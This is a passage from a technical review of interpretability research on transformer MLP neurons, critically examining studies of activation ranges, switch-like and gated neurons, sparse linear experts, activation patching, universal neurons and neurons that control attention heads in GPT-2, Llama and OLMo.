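where each token in the vocabulary makes a fixed contribution. One can calculate these contributions from the weights, rank the tokens, and see what kind of text the neuron responds to. Gibson kept the neurons whose 20th-largest contribution exceeded 5, and had DeepSeek-R1, a language model, label them. The labels include astronomy, law enforcement, US politics and several kinds of programming.

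To check the approximation, he replaced the current token with "the" at each position and measured the six heads' actual contribution. Over 1,000 texts, the median correlation with the predicted contribution was 0.95, and the approximation left about 14 per cent of the variance unexplained. It does worse on unusual texts. For example, it consistently underestimates the contribution to a religion neuron in the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of common words.

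These neurons respond very selectively, but the attention heads collect the information and each neuron applies fixed weights to it. Even the heads behave less like attention than usual, because the denominator of their attention weights is nearly constant, so each token's weight depends little on the other tokens.

Context-sensitive neurons can also make average activations misleading. Suppose a neuron activates at 2 for every token in a British text and at 0 for every token elsewhere. If 95 per cent of the occurrences of "whilst" are in British texts, its average activation is 1.9. "London", with 60 per cent, averages 1.2, and "the", with 20 per cent, averages 0.4. The list of core-tokens would look like a category of British words, with the most typical at the top, and these words might well have similar embeddings. Yet in any given text the neuron responds to "whilst" and "the" in the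 same way, and its activation is always either 2 or 0.

Pichat and colleagues expected tokens with high average activations to depend less on context. In this example their activations depend entirely on context, but a word like "whilst" almost always appears in a British context. The effect may be weaker in the actual data, which consist of 64-token passages, whereas Gibson analysed positions in the middle of the model's 1,024-token window. One could measure the effect by inserting each core-token into the same set of texts and checking whether their ranking by activation stays the same.

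### What the highest activations leave out

The problem with judging neurons by their strongest responses is older than the work on intra-neuronal attention. Gibson argues that starting from the weights makes it less likely that a pattern comes from the dataset rather than the model, and he refers to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021). Bills and colleagues nevertheless relied on each neuron's top five passages in 2023. Pichat's group used 100 core-tokens instead, but these are still only the top of a long list.

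A neuron's strongest activations can look much more concentrated on one kind of token than the rest, even if the neuron behaves no differently at high activations. Suppose 1 per cent of tokens are city names. The neuron's activations have a mean of 3 for city names and 0 for all other tokens, and both distributions are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1.

| Activation | Share of tokens that are cities |
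|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.7% |

Only 16 per cent of city names have an activation above 4, and at an activation of 2 nearly all the tokens are something else, although anyone who looked only at activations around 5 would call this a city neuron. The share of cities rises steeply between 2 and 4 simply because the neuron responds more strongly to cities than to other categories, but the rise could easily be mistaken for a threshold. The slight increase in similarity among GPT-2 XL's top core-tokens may have the same cause.

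A full test of activation-range selection would therefore sample tokens from every level of activation and measure how many belong to each category. Newer methods do part of this. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues (2025) cluster the inputs that activate a neuron most and have a language model describe each cluster. One neuron can then receive several descriptions, but moderate activations are still left out. In *Towards a Fuller Understanding of Neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa and colleagues (2023) divide the activations of vision-model neurons into a fixed number of clusters.

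In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) replaced neurons with directions learned by sparse autoencoders. These networks reconstruct a model's activations from the learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction is meant to represent one thing. But *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that zeroing only one range of a direction's activations harms other concepts less than zeroing all its activations, which suggests that some directions also carry information about more than one concept.

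### Separate ranges in trained classifiers

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) makes the strongest case for concept-specific ranges. Haider and colleagues used texts with known labels, such as articles from the AG-News dataset labeled world, sports, business, or science and technology. They recorded the activations of individual units for each label and compared the distributions.

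Their "neurons" are components of the vector that a transformer layer passes on, rather than MLP neurons. Each one is the sum of contributions from the embedding and every earlier layer, and sums of many small contributions tend to have bell-shaped distributions. GELU keeps the activations of a GPT-2 MLP neuron from falling below about −0.17, so their distribution may not be bell-shaped.

Haider and colleagues found that the activations for each label were roughly bell-shaped. One of their checks was lenient, since it allowed a maximum difference of 0.1 from the cumulative normal distribution. Even a flat distribution would pass, because it differs by about 0.06. Their figures for skewness and kurtosis are better evidence. But the shape of each distribution doesn't determine whether the distributions for different labels are separate.

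The paper's abstract describes the overlap as "minimal", but the results in an appendix are more mixed. For GPT-2 on AG-News, 23 per cent of the comparisons between labels had an overlap below 25 per cent, and 24 per cent had one above 75 per cent. The separation was clearest in BERT on DBPedia-14, a dataset of articles in 14 categories, where 86 per cent of comparisons had an overlap below 25 per cent. It was weakest in Llama-3.2-3B on a dataset of emotions, where only 4 per cent of comparisons had an overlap below 25 per cent and 42 per cent had one above 75 per cent.

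The gaps between the lowest and highest clusters in GPT-2 XL correspond to overlaps of about 45 to 70 per cent under two common definitions, even though sorting makes those clusters look more separate than they are. Some of the units that Haider and colleagues studied clearly separate their labels much better.

To test whether the ranges matter to the model, they set activations to zero. For each label and unit, they calculated the range

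mean ± 2.5 standard deviations

which covers nearly all of that label's activations. They then zeroed a unit only when its activation fell in the range, and compared this with zeroing it every time. They applied this to half of the units in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 and BERT, and to 30 per cent in Llama.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy lost on the target label: whole unit | Target label: range only | Accuracy lost on other labels: whole unit | Other labels: range only |
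|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 points | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Zeroing the range did almost as much damage to the target label and less to the others. In Llama it also had less effect on ordinary text prediction. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the AG-News ranges, compared with 12.8 for whole units. (BERT's accuracy on the other labels didn't fall with either method.)

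Some of this advantage is built into the comparison. Nearly all of the target label's activations lie within its range, so both methods treat that label almost identically. The range method leaves some of the other labels' activations unchanged, so it can hardly damage them more than the other method does. The size of the difference is still informative, because it would be close to zero if the distributions overlapped completely. But the ranges are wide. If two labels have equal spreads, the range for one covers 93 per cent of the other's activations when their means are one standard deviation apart, 69 per cent when they are two apart and 31 per cent when they are three apart. This may be why Llama still lost between 48 and 66 points on labels that the researchers were trying to preserve.

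The experiment also doesn't show that the model treats these ranges as separate categories. A later layer could use the unit's activation as a scale, with higher values counting towards "business" and lower ones towards "sports". Different labels would then have different average activations, and zeroing the unit would disrupt the scale, but no part of the model would need to detect a middle range, which usually takes several neurons.

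Haider and colleagues also compared texts at the bottom, middle and top of a label's range. For one Llama unit, texts near the middle of the science range were about core technology such as microprocessors, while those near the top also involved business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. This fits a continuous scale at least as well as separate compartments. Gemini Pro, the language model that identified the themes, had the labels and each text's position in the range, so its judgments weren't blind.

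Training may explain part of the difference from GPT-2 XL. Haider and colleagues fine-tuned their GPT-2 and BERT models to assign these labels, which trains the later layers to separate them. They did not fine-tune Llama, and its labels overlapped more on all three datasets, though this could also be because it is a different model.

Depth probably matters too. In their 12-layer GPT-2, the distributions for different labels overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6. Pichat and colleagues also found heavy overlap in the first two layers of GPT-2 XL. Neither study measured the activation ranges of MLP neurons in the later layers.

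## Neurons that behave like switches

The simplest way to divide a neuron's activations is into two ranges, off and on. Balogh (2026) argues in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* that some neurons in GPT-2 Small work this way. In his account, their on-off pattern routes tokens, so that some get the MLP layer's full nonlinear processing and others pass through with little change. This is possible in principle because, although GPT-2's neurons are ungated, several of them together can imitate a gate.

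### Neuron 2123

Balogh ran the model on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. For each MLP layer, he fitted the linear map that best predicts the layer's output from its input. The layer's nonlinear part is the difference between its output and the map's prediction. He then compared how often each of the layer's 3,072 neurons fires on the 5 per cent of tokens with the largest nonlinear part and on the 25 per cent with the smallest. A neuron counts as firing if its activation exceeds 0.1.

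In layer 11, the last layer, neuron 2123 fired on 80.7 per cent of the most nonlinear tokens and only 0.4 per cent of the most linear ones. It fired on 11.3 per cent of all tokens. Seven other neurons had the opposite pattern, firing on 75 to 99 per cent of the most linear tokens and 16 to 26 per cent of the most nonlinear ones. Balogh calls these seven "default-ON" and neuron 2123 an "exception handler".

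The number of default-ON neurons active on a token is a good predictor of whether neuron 2123 fires. It also predicts how much worse the model performs if the layer's entire output is set to zero.

| Default-ON neurons active | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 fires | Rise in perplexity without the layer | Share of the total damage (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 43.3% | 5% |
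| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 32.6% | 7% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 31.6% | 7% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 26.7% | 8% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 19.1% | 12% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 17.6% | 20% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 14.7% | 26% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 16% |

### How strict the exclusion is

Balogh describes the relation between neuron 2123 and the other seven as "a hard IF/ELSE in the learned weights". His main evidence is that neuron 2123 is 93 to 98 per cent "mutually exclusive" with each of them. This figure is the share of tokens on which only one of the two neurons fires, among those on which at least one does. For example, at least one of neurons 2123 and 2 fires on 429,427 tokens, and both fire on 18,259 of these, so their exclusivity is 95.7 per cent.

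This measure is bound to be high when one neuron fires rarely and the other often. If neuron 2123 fired only when neuron 2 was also firing, the opposite of IF/ELSE behaviour, their exclusivity would still be 86 per cent, because neuron 2 would fire alone on many tokens. If the two fired independently, it would be 89 per cent.

The published counts allow a more direct comparison between how often each default-ON neuron fires in general and how often it fires when neuron 2123 fires.

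| Default-ON neuron | Fires on all tokens | Fires when 2123 fires | Exclusivity reported | Exclusivity if unrelated (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 32% | 95.7% | 89.0% |
| 2361 | 72% | 39% | 94.5% | 89.2% |
| 2460 | 79% | 25% | 96.8% | 89.0% |
| 2928 | 87% | 33% | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| 1831 | 69% | 15% | 97.8% | 89.2% |
| 1245 | 79% | 22% | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| 2600 | 57% | 40% | 92.8% | 89.6% |

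So the paired neurons are related, and for neuron 1831 the relationship is strong. But in a hard IF/ELSE, exactly one neuron of each pair would fire on every token. Exactly one of neurons 2123 and 2 fires on 82 per cent of tokens, compared with the 72 per cent expected if they were unrelated. Neither fires on 14 per cent of tokens.

Balogh argues that this is more than a statistical tendency, citing a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. But with 500,000 tokens, even a modest tendency gives a tiny p-value. The p-value shows that some relationship exists, but it doesn't measure how strict that relationship is.

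The neurons' responses are also graded rather than split between two clear states. A switch's activations would cluster at two levels, and moving the threshold between those levels would hardly change its firing rate. Balogh tried several thresholds, and the average firing rate of the seven default-ON neurons fell from 74.5 per cent at 0.1 to 50.9 per cent at 0.5 and 23.4 per cent at 1.0. About a quarter of their activations therefore fall in each of four ranges: below 0.1, 0.1 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1.0, and above 1.0. Neuron 2123 is somewhat more switch-like, but its rate also drops, from 11.3 per cent at 0.1 to 6.2 per cent at 1.0.

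Balogh argues that the gradations don't matter for routing. He used eight neurons from the layer, mostly different ones, to predict which tokens are in the most nonlinear quarter. The predictions were 79.2 per cent accurate with on-off values and 78.8 per cent with full activations. Guessing "no" every time would be 75 per cent accurate, so neither predicts much, and the comparison can't show that the on-off pattern holds all the useful information. In predicting the size of the layer's output, full activations explained 36 per cent of the variance and on-off values 22 per cent.

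His other argument for discrete routing is that polynomials fail to fit the nonlinear part. Polynomials of degree two to seven in 50 summary dimensions of the input explained at most 6 per cent of the variance in layer 9 and 26 per cent in layer 11. But the fits used roughly 10,000 tokens, while a full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 terms and a full polynomial of degree seven has 264 million. Either there was far too little data or the fits left out most of the terms, so they could easily have failed even if the nonlinear part were a smooth function of many variables.

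### The two controls

To test whether similar neurons chosen at random would be as exclusive, Balogh drew 1,000 random sets, each with seven neurons that fire on over half of tokens and one that fires on 1 to 10 per cent. In 220 of them, the average exclusivity was higher than the real set's 95.8 per cent. He accepts that exclusivity depends partly on how often the neurons fire. A neuron that fires on less than about 4 per cent of tokens would exceed 95.8 per cent even if it were unrelated to the other seven.

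The gradient is more impressive, with neuron 2123's firing rate falling by 94.3 percentage points as the number of active default-ON neurons rises from zero to seven. The largest fall in any random set was 53.5 points.

However, Balogh found the real set by searching 3,072 neurons for those most strongly related to the nonlinear part. He picked one neuron that rises with it and seven that fall. Neurons chosen this way will tend to oppose one another, whatever the model does with them. He matched the random sets only for firing rate. A stricter control would be to pick neurons by their relation to another property of the tokens, such as word frequency, and measure how steep a gradient that search produces.

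The second control was an untrained GPT-2 Small with random weights, in which neuron 2123 fired on about 78 per cent of tokens regardless of the others. This seems to show only that neuron 2123 isn't special in an untrained model, which is to be expected because a neuron's number is an arbitrary label. The informative test would be to search the untrained model for its own best set of eight.

The same problem affects the tests on larger models. Balogh looked at the neurons in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large with the same numbers as those in GPT-2 Small, and found no comparable pattern except a faint one in Large. He notes that these are different neurons with different weights and leaves a proper search to future work, so whether larger models have such a set of neurons is still open. Within GPT-2 Small, he found versions of the pattern in layer 0 and layers 7 to 11, but none in layers 4 to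 6.

### What removing the layer shows

Removing the layer can't show that neuron 2123 routes tokens, because it removes all 3,072 neurons at once. Balogh also tested the neuron alone. Setting it to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent at every level of default-ON activity, and forcing it on when all seven default-ON neurons were active made no measurable difference. He concludes that neuron 2123 is "diagnostic, not causal".

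This conclusion is hard to reconcile with his description of the neuron elsewhere as a "consensus monitor" that triggers the layer's nonlinear computation. The architecture rules out that role. All the neurons in an MLP layer receive the same vector at the same time, and none receives another's activation, so neuron 2123 can't monitor the other seven or trigger anything in its own layer. Layer 11 is the last, so there are no later neurons for it to influence. Two neurons may never be active together even though neither controls the other, as when one computes ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x).

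"Consensus" is also an odd word for the data. The seven default-ON neurons agree as much when all are silent as when all are active. They disagree most when three or four are active, and in those cases neuron 2123 fires on only 24 or 10 per cent of tokens.

Removing the layer harms prediction more at some tokens than at others, and a handful of neurons indicate which. The tokens with no default-ON neurons active are mostly function words such as "a", "the" and "to", and the word after them is usually easy to predict. Their perplexity is only 5.4 and rises to 7.7 without the layer, but these tokens are so few that they account for about 5 per cent of the total damage. Most of the layer's benefit comes outside the supposed exceptions, since over 60 per cent of the damage is at tokens with at least five of the seven default-ON neurons active, where neuron 2123 hardly ever fires.

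Balogh nevertheless suggests skipping the layer when all seven are active, because it then multiplies the correct next token's probability by 0.85 on average and so looks like noise. Yet removing the layer from these tokens raises perplexity by 10.1 per cent, so the layer is helping by the measure the model was trained on. Both figures can be right if the 0.85 compares average probabilities. Suppose the layer changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.9 and 0.01 to 0.7 and 0.05. Their average falls from 0.455 to 0.375. Perplexity also falls, from 10.5 to 5.3, because it depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, so the second token's fivefold rise outweighs the first token's smaller proportional fall.

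Setting the layer to zero may also exaggerate its importance, because it removes any part of the output that is nearly the same for every token. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with gated neurons, answering questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 selected neurons' activations with their averages, or with values from other capital questions, barely changed the lead. The neurons therefore affected the answer without carrying any detectable information about the particular question. Replacing GPT-2's layer with its average output would show how much of the 43.3 and 10.1 per cent is due to removing this near-constant part of the output.

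### When a linear map will do

A companion study, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026), made a fairer comparison by replacing the layer with its best linear approximation. This raised perplexity by only 1.6 to 2.5 per cent for most of the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium, and by 12.3 per cent for the last layer. The increases were generally larger in the Pythia models, another family with ungated neurons. Even the least affected layer tested in each model showed an increase of between 1.9 and 8.6 per cent, and linearising the first layer of Pythia-2.8B raised perplexity by 513 per cent.

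He then trained a gate to decide, token by token, whether to use the full layer or the linear map:

gate(x) = sigmoid(w·x + b)

The gate sends the token to the linear map if the result exceeds 0.5. To train the gate, Balogh measured how much worse the model predicted the next token with the linear map, and labelled the half of the tokens whose predictions worsened least as suitable for it. In the GPT-2 models, the gate sent 25 to 56 per cent of tokens to the linear map, which raised perplexity by less than 1 per cent.

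That small drop in performance is less impressive than it seems. If replacing a layer for every token makes the model 1.6 to 2.5 per cent worse, replacing it for a random 40 per cent of tokens should make it roughly 0.6 to 1 per cent worse. The gate must do better than chance in some layers, since the gated model was slightly better than the original in four of the 23 layers tested. The gain in layer 6 was 0.06 per cent, measured on 12,000 tokens.

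The gate predicted poorly for single tokens, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.61. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random token of one kind above a random token of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) Gates with up to six hidden neurons of their own were no better overall. These results have some bearing on switch neurons because the gate has the same form as an ungated neuron. Even with weights fitted for this one purpose, such a unit is a weak guide to when GPT-2 Medium needs a layer's nonlinearity. Neuron 2123 looks much sharper partly because Balogh judged it by the *size* of the nonlinear part, much of which may make no difference to the prediction.

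Balogh found that the gate doesn't separate function words from content words, although it seemed to at first. Thirteen features of the token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3 per cent of the variation in how much damage the linear map did. He also listed 221 tokens for which the map did clear damage on average in layer 12. Of the 149 that appeared in a second set of Wikipedia articles, the map still did clear damage on average for only 47, and for 40 it was now better than the full layer. The correlation between the two sets was 0.04, and with a corpus of fiction it was −0.06.

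The instability is convincing, although the correlations probably overstate it. Some tokens occurred as few as ten times, so many of them will have made the list by chance. Keeping only tokens above a cut-off also lowers any correlation that exists.

Balogh also claims that context almost entirely determines whether a token needs the nonlinearity, but the evidence for this is weaker. He split each layer input into the token's own embedding and everything else, and trained a gate on each part. In the last layer, the context gate had an AUC of 0.605 and the token gate 0.567, against 0.609 for the full gate. In layer 12 the figures were 0.575, 0.568 and 0.579, so the token alone did almost as well as the context. The parts also overlap, because what the model adds to a token's embedding depends on the token. The same word can need the nonlinearity in one text and not in another, but the word's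 identity also has some effect.

After fine-tuning on 118 million tokens, a version of the model with four permanently linear layers had 10.2 per cent lower perplexity than the original. Balogh takes this to confirm that the nonlinearity in those layers was harmful. But ordinary fine-tuning of the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8 per cent. Fine-tuning the version with gates lowered it by 17.3 per cent, so the gates may have contributed 2.5 percentage points.

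GPT-2 contains no such gate. The experiment shows that an MLP layer is nearly linear for many tokens. This is a property of the whole layer and doesn't require any neuron to act as a switch.

### What the weights of gated neurons show

Gated neurons are a better place to look for switching, because each one multiplies two weighted sums. Gerstner and Schütze examined the weights of every neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They compared each neuron's input directions, w_gate and w_in, with its output direction, and treated two directions as similar if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

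An *enrichment* neuron writes roughly the direction it reads, strengthening something already in the residual stream. A *depletion* neuron writes roughly the opposite direction, weakening it. Either kind is *conditional* if the gate reads a different direction, so that another property of the text determines whether the strengthening or weakening happens. In all 12 models, enrichment was more common in the early-middle layers and depletion in the last few. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and over 80 per cent of these were conditional enrichment neurons.

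For most neurons, w_gate and w_in are nearly at right angles. Input-dependent gating requires the two vectors to differ in direction, but right angles aren't evidence of learned gating. Random vectors in 3,072 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.2-3B's residual stream, have a typical cosine of about 0.02, so an untrained model would show the same pattern. The similarity between what a neuron reads and what it writes is far greater than random weights would produce, but it concerns the neuron's effect, not how it selects among its inputs.

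Two input vectors at right angles can also detect the same thing, which Gerstner and Schütze call "double checking". In OLMo-7B, both input vectors of neuron 28.9766 (layer 28, neuron 9766) respond to signs that the next word is "well", and the neuron makes "well" more likely when both respond. Its highest activation in their sample was on "Oh", just before "well". A neuron with a single input vector would be active for half of all possible directions of the stream. Requiring two perpendicular vectors to respond reduces this to a quarter. This makes the neuron more selective, but the two sums are likely to rise and fall together, and if they do, it will behave much like an ungated neuron with a steeper response.

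In neuron 30.10972, one signal comes closer to controlling another. The gate opens when the residual stream contains no sign of the word "when", and the other input vector measures how strongly time-related words are expected. While the gate is open, the neuron promotes "when" in proportion to that expectation, or suppresses it if time-related words are unlikely.

Gerstner and Schütze chose examples that were easy to interpret, all from the last layers, and left ablation to later work. Their classification also relies on weights alone, which can be misleading for gated neurons. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) points out that if a gate is usually slightly negative, the neuron's average effect has the opposite sign from the one its weights suggest. A conditional enrichment neuron could therefore weaken what it reads more often than it strengthens it.

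Their own results come mainly from ungated GELU models, where this complication rarely arises. In their 405-million-parameter model, 83 per cent of neurons wrote against the direction they read, compared with half before training. They also used a good chance baseline, randomly pairing each neuron's input weights with another neuron's output weights, and none of these pairings coordinated reading and writing as closely as the trained model did. Gated and ungated models seem to differ in how often the complication arises, so findings from GPT-2 may not carry over to Llama.

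### Four combinations of signs

Whether a gated neuron switches in practice depends on the values its two sums take on real text. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool for examining these values. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of its training data and recorded, for every neuron, how often each combination of signs occurred and which texts produced the most extreme values.

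Neuron 31.9634, in the last layer, writes in the direction of "again". Both of its input vectors point away from "again", and the cosine between the two is 0.72.

| Gate's sum | Other sum | Activation | Effect on "again" | Share of tokens | Typical contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, up to 3.48 | Strengthens | 15.0% for this and the next row together | No clear pattern |
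| Negative | Positive | Negative | Weakens | | No clear pattern |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, down to −5.12 | Weakens | 67.7% | Next word is "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Negative | Positive, up to 1.58 | Strengthens | 17.3% | "Again" is correct or plausible |

The last row depends on the small dip in Swish below zero. If the gate's sum is −1 and the other sum is −4, Swish returns −0.27 and the activation is 1.08, which promotes "again". If the gate's sum is 2 and the other is −2, Swish returns 1.76 and the activation is −3.52, which suppresses it. The other sum is negative in 85 per cent of cases, and the sign of the gate's sum then determines whether the neuron promotes or suppresses "again". An on-off switch couldn't reverse the neuron's effect in this way.

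The case where "again" fits the text was the easiest to interpret, but a list of the neuron's strongest activations would have left it out, because the activation in that case never exceeds 1.58. The two sums also differed in sign more often than the weights would suggest. If stream vectors were spread evenly over all directions, two input vectors with a cosine of 0.72 would give sums of opposite signs about 25 per cent of the time. In the data, the signs differed for at least 67.7 per cent of tokens.

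This is good evidence that both factors of the product matter in a trained neuron. It isn't a full test of gating, because different texts change both sums at once. Changing only the gate's sum from positive to negative would show whether the model's tendency to predict "again" changes as expected.

Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation across a whole layer between how closely a neuron's output resembles w_in and how often its gate is positive. Neurons that weaken what they read tend to have positive gates more often than enrichment neurons do, so by this measure they are less like rarely used switches.

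### Neurons chosen by a separate network

A model can also do the selecting outside the neurons. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced each MLP layer with a large pool of neurons that have no nonlinear function at all, and added a small network that selects eight of them for each token. (The full layer has several such pools working in parallel.) A selected neuron adds

gᵢ · (w_in·x) · w_out

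to the residual stream, where gᵢ is the score the gating network gave it. All the others add nothing. To keep the search cheap, the network computes two short lists of scores and assigns each neuron one entry from each, so a pool of a million neurons needs only 2,000 scores.

These gates compete with one another, unlike those in Llama's neurons. Suppose the network could select two neurons, and three had scores of 5, 4 and 3. If the third neuron's score rose to 6, it would replace the second. The competition resembles the one in an attention head, but it is between neurons instead of positions. Once the selection is made, each neuron applies fixed weights to its input, and the whole layer is a linear map.

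Adding a nonlinear function to the neurons made the model worse. At 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 18.2 to 20.6 with Swish, 20.8 with GELU and 21.1 with ReLU. With the same computation, the design was also competitive with ordinary MLP layers, SwiGLU layers and two existing designs that select among larger or similarly small units. Equal computation doesn't mean equal training time, however, because current hardware handles dense layers more efficiently.

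Because the gate is a separate component, researchers can change the selection directly. Schug trained a four-layer model on simple children's stories and gave it prompts such as "The turtle was", for which the stories suggest "slow". He then replaced the gating scores with those from a prompt about a different noun, so the model processed "turtle" with the neurons it would have used for the other word. This shifted its predictions towards the other noun's adjective. The effect was larger when he replaced the scores at the noun than at "was", and much larger when he replaced them in all four layers than in any one. It was still only moderate, and Schug thinks this may be because the embeddings and other parts of the model also store these associations.

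## What changes when one neuron is altered

Schug swapped the neurons that processed a word and measured how the predictions changed. Ablation and activation patching test one neuron in an ordinary model in much the same way. Recordings of activations can't replace these tests, because a neuron can respond very selectively to one kind of token and still make little difference to what the model predicts.

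Suppose a neuron's activation changes from a to a′. If the final normalisation stays the same, the score of a possible next token t changes directly by

(a′ − a) · (w_out·u_t) / s

where w_out is the neuron's output direction, u_t is the vector that the model's last step uses to score token t, and s is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream. Recording the neuron gives only a. If w_out is nearly at right angles to every u_t, the direct effect is tiny however selective the neuron is, although later layers may still respond to what it writes.

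Other neurons may also have the same function as the altered one. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2 Medium, including 105 that activate for the marker at the beginning of a text. Removing one of these may change very little.

The sign of a neuron's effect can be the opposite of what its activations suggest. In the last layers, Gurnee and colleagues found "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of a related group of tokens, such as years. A neuron that suppresses years activates far more often when the next token is a year, so from its activations alone it would seem to predict years. It probably activates then because the model uses it when a year is plausible but not certain.

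### Sufficient, necessary or contributory

Patching a neuron's activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the neuron is sufficient for that behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Many neurons that contribute to a behaviour are neither sufficient nor necessary for it.

Suppose three neurons each add 1 to the score of the correct answer, and a wrong answer starts 1.5 ahead. With all three neurons, the correct answer leads by 1.5. Without one, it still leads by 0.5, so no single neuron is necessary. With only one, it trails by 0.5, so no single neuron is sufficient. Each neuron still changes the lead by 1, which makes all three *contributory*. An experiment that only checks which answer wins would miss these effects, so most studies measure changes in scores or probabilities instead.

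These terms apply to a particular behaviour on particular texts. A neuron can be "sufficient" only if the rest of the model is working, since no neuron produces an answer on its own.

### The neuron for "an"

GPT-2 has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces the following word. In 2023, a team that had started at a 48-hour hackathon looked for the place where GPT-2 Large makes this choice. They used a prompt that mentioned an apple and ended in "picked", for which the model gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made the model favour "a". The team then ran the lemon prompt again and again, each time pasting in one activation from the apple prompt, and calculated

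recovery = (patched lead − lemon lead) / (apple lead − lemon lead)

where the lead is the score of "an" minus the score of "a".

Pasting the output of the whole MLP layer 31 recovered 49 per cent of the difference, and pasting only the activation of neuron 892 in that layer recovered 50 per cent. The layer's other 5,119 neurons therefore made no net contribution to this choice.

The team also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more strongly neuron 892 activated, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations "an" was always the top prediction. The neuron's output direction has a larger dot product with the vector for "an" than with the vector for any other token.

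This is one of the clearest known cases of a single neuron with an effect that people can name. The neuron is still only contributory, because restoring it brought back just half of the difference. The team pasted activations only from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the neuron is necessary. A few other neurons also write in the direction of "an" and might make up for its loss. The 50 per cent figure comes from one pair of prompts and could be lower for others.

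Patching suggested that attention in layer 26, not neuron 892, brings the information about the fruit to the position of "picked". The neuron responds to that information and strongly affects one choice, so it shows response selectivity with a causal role.

Some neurons that promote a word are less specific. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 promotes both "though" and "however", and its activation is a much less reliable indicator of whether the model predicts "though".

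### Neurons that recur across training runs

Neuron 892 belongs to a single trained model. Gurnee and colleagues tested how often training produces the same neuron again by comparing five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting weights. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one copy, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

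With so many candidates, some correlations will be high by chance. For comparison, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the neurons of each layer in random proportions and found the best match among the mixtures. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation with real neurons was more than 0.5 higher than its average best correlation with mixtures. A neuron that averaged 0.8 with real neurons and 0.25 with mixtures would qualify.

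Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium met this standard, a little over 1 per cent. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, but the random mixtures are a good baseline because they would match as well as real neurons if individual neurons had no special status.

Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, and most are easy to interpret. But they are identified by comparing activations across models, which doesn't show that a neuron affects the output. To study those effects, Gurnee and colleagues examined the neurons' weights and intervened on the neurons.

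### How a neuron switches off an attention head

Some neurons control attention heads, which makes them especially relevant to selection. Heads in GPT-2 often give nearly all their attention to the first token in the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so its key and value are the same in every text that begins with the same marker. For the median head in GPT-2 Medium, the output produced from this value is 19.4 times shorter than the average output from other tokens. A head that attends only to the first token therefore adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

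Neuron 3594 in layer 4 uses this to control head 0 in layer 5. When the neuron activates, it adds its output direction to the stream at the current position. The head computes its query from that stream, so the query changes too. The new query matches the first token's key more closely. If we ignore normalisation, the first token's score rises by

a · (W_Q·w_out)·k_first / √d

where a is the neuron's activation, W_Q is the matrix that produces the head's queries, k_first is the first token's key, and d is the length of a key. The softmax then gives the first token a larger share of the attention, which leaves less for all the other positions.

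Suppose the first token has a score of 1 and two later words have scores of 2 and 1. The attention weights are then 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. If the neuron raises the first token's score to 5, the weights become 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The ratio between the two words' weights is still 2.7 to 1, but together they now receive 6 per cent of the attention instead of 79 per cent. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about a twelfth its former size.

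To test this, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the neuron's contribution only from that head's input. When the neuron had been active, the deletion reduced the head's attention to the first token and made the head's output larger. They reported similar effects in five more pairs of neurons and heads. They measured the effects on the heads rather than on the model's predictions, so how much the predictions depend on these neurons remains open.

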